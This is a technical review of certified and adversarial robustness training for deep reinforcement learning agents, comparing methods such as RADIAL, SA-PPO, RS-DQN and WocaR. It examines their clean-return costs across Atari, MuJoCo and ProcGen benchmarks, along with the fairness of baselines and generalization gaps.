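The other RADIAL loss, which Oikarinen and colleagues call Approach #1, is an upper bound on the DQN loss under any allowed perturbation. For the action taken, it measures the squared distance from the DQN target to the further bound on the Q-value. For every other action, it adds the squared distance from the Q-value to its further bound. Because the loss doesn't compare actions with each other, it penalizes every range of Q-values with nonzero width, even where the ranges are so far apart that no perturbation could change the action.

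This loss produced the fully certified Freeway agent that scored 21.75 at every attack strength. Full certification doesn't show that the agent ignored the screen, because SA-DQN was also fully certified on Freeway and scored 30.0. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence from a different experiment, which trained a standard DQN on Freeway while an attacker perturbed its frames. This agent scored 21.73 on unperturbed frames and between 21.20 and 23.07 under test attacks of one, four and fifty steps. A DQN trained without the attacker scored 33.00 on unperturbed frames and 0.00 under all of those attacks.

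Two agents from different groups, trained with different algorithms, ended up with almost the same score and almost no sensitivity to attacks. The simplest policy that could produce this is to hold the joystick up throughout, since a collision in Freeway only pushes the player back, and both agents may have learned something close to it. Logging the agents' actions or showing them a blank screen would help check this, but the published tables include no such test.

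On Pong, the agent trained with the upper-bound loss scored 9.9. It must have used the screen, because a player that ignored the ball would lose nearly every rally and score near −21. It was a mediocre player, but 95.0% of its actions were certified. On RoadRunner, the agent trained with the same loss had a clean return of 40,815, 5.9% below the standard agent's, but none of its actions were certified, and its return fell to 4,240 under attack at 1/255.

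These results suggest that the balance between the ordinary loss and the penalty on wide ranges differs from game to game. In Freeway, rewards are rare and the Q-values of different actions are nearly equal, so the ordinary loss does little to separate them and the penalty can easily dominate. In RoadRunner, rewards are frequent, so the ordinary loss may outweigh the penalty. This is an inference from the scores, and no published run tests it by varying the reward rate.

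### Attacks during training

Naive adversarial training, which uses neither bounds nor a robustness regularizer, also causes collapses. An attacker perturbs the observations while the agent plays, and an ordinary algorithm learns from the resulting episodes. Zhang and colleagues attacked either half or all of the training steps. The table gives clean returns on simulated robots:

| Agent | Standard | 50% attacked | 100% attacked |
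|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3167.6 | 174 | 6.1 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4619.5 | −11 | −113 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5270.6 | 234 | 141.4 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3302 | 2694 | 973 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1870 | 1818 | 462 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1487 | 1522 | 1082 |

(The DDPG figures for 50% come from the paper's full results. Its summary table repeats the standard agent's clean returns in that row.)

The PPO agents also gained no robustness. Under the strongest attack, the Hopper agents scored 42 and 3.6, while the standard agent scored 733. On Atari, a DQN trained with half its frames under attack scored 25.4 on Freeway and 22,944 on RoadRunner, far below the standard scores. Under PGD, its scores dropped to 0.0 and 14.0.

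The training data probably caused these failures. Loose bounds can't have, because the training used none, and no regularizer rewarded constant policies. An agent that acts on false observations falls over early, so it gathers little experience of walking. Hopper gives roughly one point for each step the robot stays upright, so a return of 6.1 means that it fell almost at once. PPO learns only from its latest batch of episodes, all of which come from the attacked policy. DDPG stores up to a million past steps and learns from those. At the 50% setting, the stored steps mix attacked and unattacked experience, which may explain why DDPG lost much less.

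SA-PPO supports this reading. It uses the same perturbation budget, but puts the perturbations only in the loss, so the agent still acts on accurate observations while it gathers data. Its certified-bounds version scored 3704.1 on Hopper, more than the standard agent. The comparison isn't perfect, since SA-PPO also increases its budget gradually. (Training against an attacker that learns alongside the agent has an additional problem, because the policy can get stuck at a stationary point where no small change improves it.)

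### RS-DQN: one network to learn values, another to act

Fischer and colleagues wanted certificates without the damage that adversarial training does to a Q-network. Their system, Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN), divides the work between two networks of the same size:

1. The *student* network plays the game, with some random noise for exploration, and the system stores the steps in the usual memory.
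2. The *Q-network* learns from that memory with the ordinary DQN loss and has no robustness term.
3. The student learns to pick the action that the Q-network ranks highest. The robustness loss applies only to this imitation step, using interval bounds over the perturbation box.

At test time, only the student plays. Both networks have a dueling architecture, which splits a Q-value into a value for the state and an advantage for each action. The state's value adds the same amount to every action's Q-value, so only the advantages need to be robust. Fischer and colleagues found this architecture "particularly critical" for provable training. Between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, they gradually shifted the loss from plain imitation to certified imitation while increasing the perturbation budget from 0 to 1/255.

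The certified student's scores are averages over 15 games. The last column gives the average size, in units of 1/255, of the largest perturbation for which the verifier could prove that the action would not change.

| Game | Standard DQN | Certified RS-DQN | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 32.53 | 2.03 |
| BankHeist | 222.00 | 154.00 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.20 | 5.13 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | 90.47 | 1.38 |
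| RoadRunner | 9,406.67 | 5,166.67 | 1.23 |

Fischer and colleagues describe the certified scores as similar to the baseline's but slightly lower. This is accurate for Freeway and Boxing, where the clean-return cost was 1.4% and 5.6%, but the cost was 45% on RoadRunner, and on Pong the agent lost 15 of a possible 42 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RS-DQN, because the baseline used its best snapshot from training while the certified student used its final weights. Scores also varied widely. On RoadRunner, the baseline's standard deviation of 13,596 exceeds its mean, because agents usually mastered the first level and then scored close to zero on the next. Both agents were weak on BankHeist compared with the standard DQN of Zhang and colleagues, which scored 1308.4.

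Later papers quote much better scores for RS-DQN, such as 19.73 on Pong and 12,106.67 on RoadRunner. These scores come from a different version, which learned from PGD attacks, had no certified loss, and faced an attacker during training. On Freeway, BankHeist, Pong and RoadRunner, that version scored higher with the training attacker than without it (19.73 versus 16.73 on Pong). It isn't obvious why an attacker would improve learning, so differences of this size may be chance variation between runs.

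The design narrows down the possible causes of the failure on Pong. The robustness loss does not update the Q-network, so it can't have distorted the Q-values directly. Either the student could not imitate the Q-network's choices within the interval bounds, or it played so badly that the memory filled with poor experience and the Q-network learned poorly too. Testing the Q-network separately would distinguish these causes, but the paper reports scores only for the student.

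Fischer and colleagues argue that, given enough random samples, the Q-network will approach the correct values whatever the student learns. Theorems on Q-learning support this only if the exploring agent, here the student, acts randomly enough. They noticed that the student lags behind the Q-network and might need more varied experience, so they quadrupled its exploration noise. They did not measure whether this widened the range of states it visited.

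A direct test would count the distinct states an agent visits during training, with and without the robustness loss. The failed runs described here don't include such a count. The training settings give one weak hint. Oikarinen and colleagues ended training with 1% random actions on RoadRunner and 5% on the other games, and their altered losses did the most damage on RoadRunner. But they altered those losses on only two games, which differ in many other ways.

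### Warm starts and growing budgets

Almost all the certified agents here trained for a period without the robustness loss. RADIAL-DQN started from a trained standard agent, and its budget rose during the first 4 million of its 4.5 million robust training steps. SA-DDPG trained for a million steps without the regularizer, half a million with a rising budget, and half a million at the full budget. SA-PPO increased its budget throughout the first three quarters of training.

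A growing budget gives the network time to adapt. In the toy network, w equals 10ε for small perturbations, so the default RADIAL penalty stays at zero until ε reaches 0.07. Training first adjusts the rankings closest to flipping and penalizes the others later. With a warm start, the loss also preserves a good ranking of actions from the outset, instead of the random ranking of an untrained network.

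It is unclear how much return these measures save on Atari. Oikarinen and colleagues write that starting from a trained agent generally helps RADIAL agents reach high clean returns, but they give no scores for Atari agents trained without that start. On ProcGen, they found that fine-tuning a standard agent and training from scratch gave similar results. But even the agents trained from scratch had 2.5 million standard steps before 22.5 million robust ones, so the comparison doesn't test robust training without any warm-up. The Freeway agent trained with the upper-bound loss collapsed despite a warm start.

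The tighter bounds of CROWN-IBP enabled SA-DQN to learn BankHeist, but they did not help RADIAL-DQN, whose loss uses an adaptive margin. RADIAL-DQN scored 1337.5 on that game with CROWN-IBP and 1349.5 with interval bounds.

Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, tested whether continuing to raise the budget slowly would produce robustness to larger perturbations. They found that simply stepping up the budget "works extremely poorly". As the budget grew, RADIAL agents often lost a large part of their clean return and their robustness at the same time. Wu and Vorobeychik say that interval bounds are too loose to be meaningful except at small budgets.

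Their remedy allows several attempts at each budget increase, because any one attempt may fail. At each budget, the algorithm trains from the best agent so far, up to a fixed number of times. It keeps the best result and moves on once that result meets a threshold. If that agent already withstands the next few budgets, the algorithm can skip them. RADIAL training goes through every budget in the sequence, and its threshold is on clean return. The algorithm retrains any agent that falls below this threshold and stops if training fails at several budgets in a row.

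Wu and Vorobeychik report near-perfect scores on Pong under perturbations of up to 25/255, with minimal loss of clean return across the four Atari games. They also report a score of −17.7 for RADIAL-DQN on Pong at 5/255, where Oikarinen and colleagues had reported 21.0. Wu and Vorobeychik used a 30-step attack, which may account for some of the difference. One variant of their method replaces interval bounds with attacked observations, so training no longer keeps the bounds tight and certificates become harder to obtain.

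Retraining from the same starting point helps only if runs can end differently, so the method assumes that some collapses are due to chance. Selecting the best of several runs also raises the reported clean return, so measuring the clean-return cost fairly would require giving the standard agent the same number of attempts and keeping its best run too.

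## Simulated robots: reported gains and what re-runs found

The first published results on the MuJoCo robots included more gains in clean return than drops. Zhang and colleagues built certified bounds into the PPO loss and raised its clean return on Humanoid by 21%. The same approach more than doubled DDPG's clean return on Walker2d. Two later groups retrained PPO agents on some of the same robots and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. They confirmed a gain on Hopper but found that clean return fell on HalfCheetah. Some of the disagreement comes from the standard agents, whose scores vary between papers by as much as many of the reported gains.

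### A penalty on shifts of the action

For each joint, a PPO policy outputs a mean action, and the agent draws its actual action from a normal distribution around that mean. Zhang and colleagues use the same spread in every state, so a false observation can change only the mean. The regularizer in SA-PPO, their version of PPO, is

$$\frac12\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)$$

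Here μ(s) lists the mean actions in state s, and Σ holds the variance of each joint's action. For each state, the formula uses the allowed perturbation that shifts the means most. It divides each joint's shift by that joint's standard deviation, squares the result, and sums over the joints.

With the factor of one half, this sum equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two action distributions, a common measure of how much they differ. The theorem that bounds the return lost to an adversary uses total variation distance instead. That distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so it is small whenever the penalty is small.

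Suppose the mean action for one joint is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an allowed perturbation can move the mean anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The largest shift is 0.2, or 0.4 standard deviations, so the penalty is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. This penalty implies that the total variation distance is at most 0.2, and its true value is about 0.16.

DDPG outputs a single action, so, as with DQN, the total variation distance between two different actions is always 1, however close they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine adding normally distributed noise to each action, which makes the distance proportional to how far the action moved, for small shifts. The regularizer in SA-DDPG is then the largest distance, not squared, that a perturbation can move the action.

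Both penalties depend only on the size of the shift, so a shift toward a better action adds as much to the loss as an equally large one that makes the robot fall.

### Gradient search or convex bounds

SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, like SA-DQN, can either search for the worst observation or compute an upper bound by convex relaxation. With the PPO penalty, an ordinary gradient search that starts at the accurate observation never moves, because the shift and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step and so moves the search off the starting point. They run ten steps for PPO and five for DDPG.

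The convex bound can overstate the shift. If the verifier gives a range of 0 to 0.6 for the joint in the example, instead of the true 0.1 to 0.5, the largest shift becomes 0.3 and the penalty 0.18. The range is 1.5 times as wide, but the penalty is more than twice its true value because the shift is squared. One might therefore expect the convex version to lose more clean return than the SGLD version.

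Only the convex version yields useful certificates. DDPG's actions run from −1 to 1, so a guaranteed range of width 2 rules out no action. Zhang and colleagues found that the bounds on how far a standard DDPG agent's action could move were usually close to that width, even with a tighter verifier. SA-DDPG's bounds were a few times smaller on all five robot tasks. For PPO, the certificate is an upper limit on the KL divergence.

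### The original results

The table gives clean returns from Zhang and colleagues, with standard deviations over 50 episodes. The last column is the clean-return cost of the convex version.

| Algorithm and robot | Standard | SGLD | Convex | Cost (convex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3168 ± 542 | 3523 ± 329 | 3704 ± 2 | −16.9% |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4620 ± 38 | 4912 ± 189 | 4487 ± 61 | 2.9% |
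| PPO, Humanoid | 5271 ± 1074 | 6624 ± 26 | 6401 ± 157 | −21.4% |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3302 ± 762 | 3068 ± 223 | 3128 ± 453 | 5.3% |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1870 ± 1418 | 3318 ± 680 | 4540 ± 1562 | −142.8% |
| DDPG, Ant | 1487 ± 850 | 2186 ± 534 | 2254 ± 430 | −51.6% |

All the DDPG agents also scored the maximum of 1000 on InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, so that task can't show a gain.

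The convex version had a higher clean return than the SGLD version in four of the six rows, including DDPG on Walker2d, where it was ahead by 1222 points. On Freeway, by contrast, SA-DQN lost 4 points when trained with bounds and almost none when trained against attacks. One possible reason, which the table doesn't test, is that the bounds are probably tighter for robot policies, which are small networks with short inputs.

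Each row shows one agent per method, so the results depend on which agent was chosen. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per setting and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack. That agent's clean return could be well above or below the median clean return of the 11.

The SA-PPO paper includes box plots of all its PPO agents, at least 15 per setting. On Humanoid, the median and both quartiles of clean return were higher for SA-PPO than for standard PPO. On Hopper and Walker2d, the paper reports "almost no performance drop". It claims a consistent gain only for Humanoid, so the 16.9% gain on Hopper in the table may partly reflect which agents the table shows.

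The tuning could have favoured either agent. Zhang and colleagues took the PPO settings from another group's search for the best standard agent and used them unchanged for SA-PPO, which helps the standard agent. But they also chose the weight of the SA-PPO penalty from six values, which could have helped SA-PPO because the standard agent had no equivalent choice.

### RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO

RADIAL-DQN penalizes overlap between the Q-value ranges of different actions. This doesn't work for robots, whose actions are continuous. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues instead use an upper bound on the ordinary loss. They had tried the same type of bound with DQN, and it failed on Freeway.

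In PPO, the credit for an action is its advantage multiplied by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. RADIAL-PPO replaces the new probability with the worst value it could have under perturbation, which is the lowest value if the action turned out well and the highest if it turned out badly.

Suppose the robot with the joint described above tried the action 0.5. If the mean stays at 0.3, the ratio is 1. Moving the mean to 0.1 makes the action less likely and lowers the ratio to 0.79, while moving it to 0.5 raises the ratio to 1.08. If the action was a good one, RADIAL-PPO uses 0.79. Training can raise this ratio by moving the mean closer to 0.5 or by narrowing the range of possible means. So, unlike the SA-PPO penalty, this loss depends on whether a shift leads toward good or bad actions. RADIAL-PPO trains on a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary PPO loss.

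WocaR-PPO, by Liang and colleagues, accounts for effects further in the future. Like WocaR-DQN, it trains an extra network to estimate the return under the worst attack. Because a robot's actions are continuous, a verifier first bounds the action that the policy could take in the next state under perturbation. A 50-step gradient search then finds the action within those bounds that has the lowest estimated value.

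Training of this kind can change the whole gait, not just how the policy responds to errors. Liang and colleagues give the example of two paths home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are safe when observations are accurate, but a small error on the path near the bomb is fatal. Their Walker2d agent, trained with WocaR-PPO, learned to lower its body. A low posture is presumably harder to topple but may not be the fastest way to walk, so the agent could lose clean return even where small errors hardly change its actions.

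WocaR-PPO reportedly kept competitive clean returns, but the plot behind this claim shows only robust agents, so it can't be used to measure the clean-return cost relative to standard PPO.

### Two re-runs

Oikarinen and colleagues retrained standard PPO and the convex version of SA-PPO with Zhang and colleagues' code, alongside RADIAL-PPO. They trained every agent for about 4.1 million steps, roughly twice as many as Zhang and colleagues used on Hopper and Walker2d. They also raised the perturbation budget used in training on Walker2d from 0.05 to 0.075.

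Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, retrained the same methods and WocaR-PPO as baselines for their own method, BARPO. They trained 17 agents per method with the official implementations and reported the median. They used identical settings for every method except the regularization weights, which they tuned separately. Their budget was 0.05 on Walker2d, 0.075 on Hopper, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same budgets on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

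The table lists clean returns by year of publication, from Zhang and colleagues (2020), Oikarinen and colleagues (2021), and Li and colleagues (2025), with clean-return costs in parentheses. The 2020 and 2021 SA-PPO figures are for the convex version. Li and colleagues describe both versions but list a single SA result without naming the version.

| Robot | Year | Standard PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
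|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2020 | 3168 | 3704 (−16.9%) | – | – |
| Hopper | 2021 | 2741 | 3585 (−30.8%) | 3738 (−36.4%) | – |
| Hopper | 2025 | 3081 | 3518 (−14.2%) | 3254 (−5.6%) | 3629 (−17.8%) |
| Walker2d | 2020 | 4620 | 4487 (2.9%) | – | – |
| Walker2d | 2021 | 3635 | 3776 (−3.9%) | 5252 (−44.5%) | – |
| Walker2d | 2025 | 4662 | 4875 (−4.6%) | 2531 (45.7%) | 4226 (9.4%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2021 | 5566 | 4175 (25.0%) | 4724 (15.1%) | – |
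| HalfCheetah | 2025 | 5048 | 4780 (5.3%) | 4739 (6.1%) | 4723 (6.4%) |
| Ant | 2025 | 5381 | 5367 (0.3%) | 4358 (19.0%) | 4069 (24.4%) |

Every robust method scored above standard PPO on Hopper in every paper that tested it. SA-PPO made little difference on Walker2d in any of the three papers, with clean returns ranging from 2.9% below standard PPO's to 4.6% above.

On HalfCheetah, every robust agent lost clean return, but the size of the loss is uncertain. SA-PPO lost 25.0% in one paper and 5.3% in the other. In the 2025 comparison, SA-PPO's standard deviation over episodes was 1456, so its 268-point loss is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, about 219.

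Oikarinen and colleagues also found that standard PPO on HalfCheetah tolerated moderate perturbations without robust training. They used the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which searches for the observation that changes the policy's action most. At a budget of 0.075, half of the training budget, standard PPO still scored 5179, while SA-PPO scored 4179. At the full budget of 0.15, standard PPO fell to 1484 and SA-PPO stayed at 4173. Under this attack, SA-PPO made up for its lower clean return only when perturbations were near the size used in training.

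The largest contradiction between the papers is in the results for RADIAL-PPO on Walker2d, which beat its standard agent by 44.5% in 2021 and trailed it by 45.7% in 2025. The difference in perturbation budget can't easily explain this, because the 2025 budget was smaller, which should make training easier.

Training length is a more plausible explanation. Liang and colleagues report that RADIAL-PPO needs more steps to converge, and that their own method used half as many on this robot. Li and colleagues plot the training of their own agents on Walker2d over about 1,000 iterations, which is about 2 million steps at the 2,048 steps per iteration that Zhang and colleagues used. If RADIAL-PPO was trained for the same number of steps, it had half the training of the 2021 agent.

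Chance may also explain some of the difference. If RADIAL-PPO sometimes learns to walk very well but often doesn't, a single good agent could score 5252 even though the median of 17 agents is 2531. In that case, a user should expect a score of about 2531.

Both groups ran these comparisons to promote a new method of their own. RADIAL-PPO had the highest clean return of the robust agents on all three robots in its own paper, but the lowest on Hopper and Walker2d in the 2025 paper. The separate tuning of the regularization weights and the larger number of agents give some protection against bias toward a group's own method.

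Agents that gave up more clean return did not reliably gain more robustness. Li and colleagues report the lowest return of each agent across six attacks:

| Robot | Standard PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79 | 1286 | 993 | 1171 |
| Walker2d | 336 | 997 | 426 | 1064 |
| HalfCheetah | −213 | 1443 | 1327 | 2270 |
| Ant | −3107 | 2355 | 2364 | 1830 |

On Ant, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO were about equally robust, but SA-PPO lost almost no clean return while RADIAL-PPO lost 19.0%. WocaR-PPO lost the most clean return on Ant and was the least robust of the three. On Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO lost nearly half of its clean return and gained only 90 points in the worst case. The HalfCheetah results fit a trade-off between clean return and robustness a little better, since WocaR-PPO lost slightly more clean return than the other two and was much more robust.

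These tables from the two re-runs contain no certificates, so they can't show whether the agents with higher clean returns were also harder to certify.

### Weak baselines

The standard PPO agents on Walker2d scored 4620, 3635 and 4662 in the three papers. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same code as Zhang and colleagues and trained for twice as long, yet their standard agent scored 21% lower. The most likely cause is variation between training runs, unless longer training hurts PPO on this robot.

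The low baseline accounts for much of RADIAL-PPO's gain. RADIAL-PPO's score of 5252 is 44.5% above that baseline of 3635, but only 13.7% and 12.6% above the stronger standard agents' scores of 4620 and 4662, so roughly three fifths of the gain disappears. This comparison is rough because the agents were trained under different protocols. It probably still overstates the gain, because RADIAL-PPO had twice as many training steps as Zhang and colleagues' standard agent.

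A weak baseline can make a loss in clean return look like a gain. In the 2021 paper, SA-PPO's return of 3776 on Walker2d is 3.9% higher than the standard agent's in the same paper, but 18% lower than the 2020 standard agent's.

The DDPG gains have a related cause. On Walker2d, standard DDPG scored 1870, with a standard deviation of 1418, while standard PPO scored 4620. SA-DDPG scored 4540, a large gain over a base algorithm that had largely failed, but no better than standard PPO. Similarly, SA-DDPG raised the return on Ant from 1487 to 2254, but the median standard PPO agent of Li and colleagues scored 5381, probably after longer training. On Hopper, where standard DDPG already did well, SA-DDPG lost 5.3%.

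Someone who has to use DDPG would still benefit from the penalty on Walker2d and Ant. These gains show that the penalty can repair unstable training, but not that it would improve an agent that already learns well.

On Humanoid, tuning the baseline made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues' standard agent scored only about 2000 after 10 million steps with the published PPO settings, and about 5000 once they found better learning rates. SA-PPO scored about as well with either group of settings. If they had kept the old settings, they could have reported that SA-PPO beat the standard agent by about 220% instead of 21%.

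The remaining 21% might or might not shrink further with more tuning. SA-PPO's tolerance of poor learning rates is still useful, because a user with no time to tune the learning rate would get a much better Humanoid agent from SA-PPO than from standard PPO. The re-runs by Oikarinen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues don't include Humanoid, so the evidence for the gain is Zhang and colleagues' own runs, at least 15 per method. That is stronger evidence than a single agent, but it comes from one group and one implementation.

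### Larger inputs, fewer falls and smoother policies

Later results don't support the link that Zhang and colleagues draw between the gains and high-dimensional inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that Humanoid, which has 376 inputs, is usually hard to train, and that SA-DDPG improved on Ant (111 inputs) and Walker2d (17). However, the most consistent gains are on Hopper, which has 11 inputs. SA-PPO scored the same as standard PPO on Ant, and none of its versions gained more than 6.3% on Walker2d. The DDPG gains on Ant and Walker2d match the weakness of standard DDPG better than they match the number of inputs.

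A second possible explanation is that robust agents fall less often. An episode on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant or Humanoid ends early if the robot falls, so the agent earns no further reward. HalfCheetah episodes always run to full length. A standard agent that falls in a few episodes will have a lower mean return and a large spread between episodes. If robust training prevents falls, it should raise the mean and shrink the spread.

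The next table compares the standard deviation over episodes for standard PPO and SA-PPO. The 2021 values are the published standard errors multiplied by the square root of 50, the number of episodes.

| Robot and year | Standard PPO | SA-PPO | Cost of SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 2020 | 1074 | 157 | −21.4% |
| Hopper, 2020 | 542 | 2 | −16.9% |
| Hopper, 2021 | 890 | 399 | −30.8% |
| Hopper, 2025 | 638 | 272 | −14.2% |
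| Ant, 2025 | 1308 | 94 | 0.3% |
| Walker2d, 2020 | 38 | 61 | 2.9% |
| Walker2d, 2021 | 359 | 1315 | −3.9% |
| Walker2d, 2025 | 22 | 278 | −4.6% |
| HalfCheetah, 2021 | 62 | 211 | 25.0% |
| HalfCheetah, 2025 | 526 | 1456 | 5.3% |

All the gains above 5% came with a smaller spread in returns. On Walker2d, the standard agents from 2020 and 2025 already had almost no spread, so there were few falls to prevent. Fewer falls can't raise the return on HalfCheetah, the only robot on which every robust method lost clean return.

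Hopper fits the explanation best. The best robust agents in the three papers have clean returns between 3684 and 3738, with standard deviations of at most about 30. This looks like the score of a Hopper that stays upright for the whole episode. The standard agents score 500 to 1000 points lower and vary much more from one episode to the next.

Zhang and colleagues' Humanoid results allow a rough estimate of how much of convex SA-PPO's reported gain came from fewer falls. The standard agent scored 5271 ± 1074 on accurate observations and 5648 ± 87 with random noise added within the perturbation budget. Random noise is unlikely to make the agent walk better, so the clean episodes probably included a few early falls. If the agent earns 5648 when it doesn't fall, convex SA-PPO still scores 753 points more. Fewer falls would then account for about a third of the reported 1130-point gain, and better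 walking for the rest.

On Ant, SA-PPO cut the standard deviation of returns from 1308 to 94 and left the mean the same. If a few bad episodes caused the standard agent's spread, its typical episode must have scored higher than SA-PPO's. The penalty would then have lost about as much return on good episodes as it gained by avoiding bad ones. RADIAL-PPO had a similar standard deviation of 98, but its mean was 19.0% lower.

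A third explanation, compatible with the second, is smoothness. A policy whose actions change little when its inputs change a little may correct small wobbles without the overreactions that topple the robot. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers had used a similar smoothness penalty to improve generalization, not robustness. But a smooth policy can't react sharply when that would be best, which may be why robust agents run more slowly on HalfCheetah.

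The published returns combine the effect of smoothness on falls with its effect on speed. Counts of early terminations and the average reward per step before them would separate the two. Varying the penalty's weight on a well-tuned standard agent would also help, since a gain from stability should appear at small weights and a loss of speed should grow with larger ones.

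## ProcGen: the cost on training levels and on unseen levels

Researchers score Atari and MuJoCo agents on the same game or robot they trained on, so a high score can come from general skill or from memorized responses. If certified training removed only memorized responses, the drop in clean return would matter little to someone using the agent in new situations. In ProcGen, researchers can measure return separately on training levels and unseen levels.

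A number called the seed determines each level's layout, textures and objects. The *generalization gap* is an agent's average return on its training levels, usually 200 of them, minus its average return on levels from other seeds.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO and RADIAL-PPO agents on three ProcGen games. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and in Jumper, the player searches a map for a carrot. Both games give 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so an average of 8.31 means the agent finished about 83% of its levels. In Fruitbot, the player steers through gaps in walls, gaining points for fruit and losing points for other objects.

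Both agents trained for 25 million steps, which makes this comparison fairer than the one on Atari, where RADIAL-DQN trained for longer than its standard agent. RADIAL-PPO gave equal weight to the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss, a default that Oikarinen and colleagues did not tune. The table gives clean returns over 1,000 episodes on each set of levels:

| Game | PPO, training levels | RADIAL-PPO, training levels | Cost | PPO, new levels | RADIAL-PPO, new levels | Cost |
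|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 30.20 | 28.03 | 7.2% | 26.09 | 26.08 | 0.0% |
| CoinRun | 8.31 | 7.12 | 14.3% | 6.65 | 6.66 | −0.2% |
| Jumper | 8.69 | 6.59 | 24.2% | 4.22 | 3.85 | 8.8% |

RADIAL-PPO earned lower returns than PPO on the training levels of every game, but it matched PPO on new levels of Fruitbot and CoinRun. It also scored lower on new Jumper levels, but the gap is only 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance could explain it.

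Robustness also carried over to new levels. Under a PGD attack at 5/255, RADIAL-PPO scored 25.81 on new Fruitbot levels, while PPO fell to 8.51. On these numbers alone, a user who cared only about new levels would give up almost no clean return for robustness.

### Top actions and sampled actions

At test time, a PPO agent can either take its most probable action or draw one at random according to its policy's probabilities. The first table uses the most probable action. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the same agents with sampled actions:

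| Game | PPO, training levels | RADIAL-PPO, training levels | Cost | PPO, new levels | RADIAL-PPO, new levels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 28.11 | 24.59 | 12.5% | 24.63 | 22.18 | 9.9% |
| CoinRun | 9.27 | 7.98 | 13.9% | 7.99 | 7.14 | 10.6% |
| Jumper | 8.90 | 8.09 | 9.1% | 5.84 | 5.52 | 5.5% |

With sampled actions, RADIAL-PPO scored lower on new levels in all three games. The deficits on Fruitbot and CoinRun are more than four standard errors, but the Jumper deficit is again small enough to be due to chance.

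The clean-return cost on new levels depends heavily on the rule, although Oikarinen and colleagues describe the results for the two rules as similar. Sampling is the usual choice on ProcGen. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) checked the code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-like agents.

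Keshari also trained PPO agents for 8 million steps and tested each one both by always taking its top action and by sampling its actions. On new levels, sampling raised the CoinRun score from 3.57 to 5.72 and lowered the Fruitbot score from 25.79 to 22.89. Oikarinen and colleagues' agents show the same pattern. One possible explanation, which Keshari did not test separately, is that an agent that always takes its top action can get stuck repeating a failed move, while sampling eventually gets it out. In Fruitbot, the screen keeps scrolling, so the agent is less likely to get stuck and random deviations mostly cause mistakes.

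Letting each agent use its better rule seems fairest. On the training levels, both agents did better taking their top actions on Fruitbot and sampling on CoinRun and Jumper, so a user could choose the rule without seeing any new levels. With those rules, the cost on new levels is zero on Fruitbot, 10.6% on CoinRun and 5.5% on Jumper.

The CoinRun figure understates the loss, because an agent that acts at random also finishes some levels. Keshari measured a random score of 3.28 on new CoinRun levels. Measured from that baseline, PPO's lead over chance is 4.71 points and RADIAL-PPO's is 3.86, a cost of 18%. (The two papers drew different sets of levels, so this is approximate.)

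Sampling also weakens the case for accepting a lower clean return. At the training budget of 1/255, PPO scored 5.86 on new Jumper levels under attack and RADIAL-PPO scored 5.55. On CoinRun, the scores were 7.06 and 7.21, a difference within the noise. RADIAL-PPO had a clear advantage on these two games only under stronger attacks. On Fruitbot, it already led at 1/255, with 22.12 to PPO's 20.13. A stronger attack than PGD might have shown a larger gap between the agents.

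An action certificate guarantees only that an attacker can't change the agent's top action. If the agent samples its actions, the attacker can still change the probabilities of the others. The ProcGen tables don't include certification rates for either sampling or always taking the top action.

### Memorization or underfitting

Oikarinen and colleagues observe that the generalization gap is often smaller for RADIAL-PPO. On accurate observations it is smaller in all three games under both rules. With top actions, it falls from 4.11 to 1.95 on Fruitbot and from 1.66 to 0.46 on CoinRun.

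A small gap between return on training levels and return on new levels doesn't show that an agent generalizes well. An agent that acted at random would do about equally badly on both and have a gap near zero. RADIAL-PPO's gap shrank because its return on training levels fell, while its return on new levels never rose more than 0.01 above PPO's.

Suppose an agent finishes 90% of its training levels and 70% of unseen ones. We might attribute 70 percentage points of its training figure to general skill and the other 20 to memorizing those levels. A regularizer that prevents memorization would lower the training figure toward 70% and leave the unseen figure unchanged, or even raise it, because the network would have to rely on general rules. A regularizer that makes the agent underfit, meaning it learns less of everything, would lower both figures.

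When the agent always takes its most probable action, the results on Fruitbot and CoinRun look like reduced memorization. When it samples actions from its policy, much of the loss on training levels also appears on new levels, which suggests underfitting. On Fruitbot, RADIAL-PPO lost 3.52 points on training levels and 2.45 on new ones, or about 70% as much. The corresponding figures were 66% on CoinRun and 40% on Jumper.

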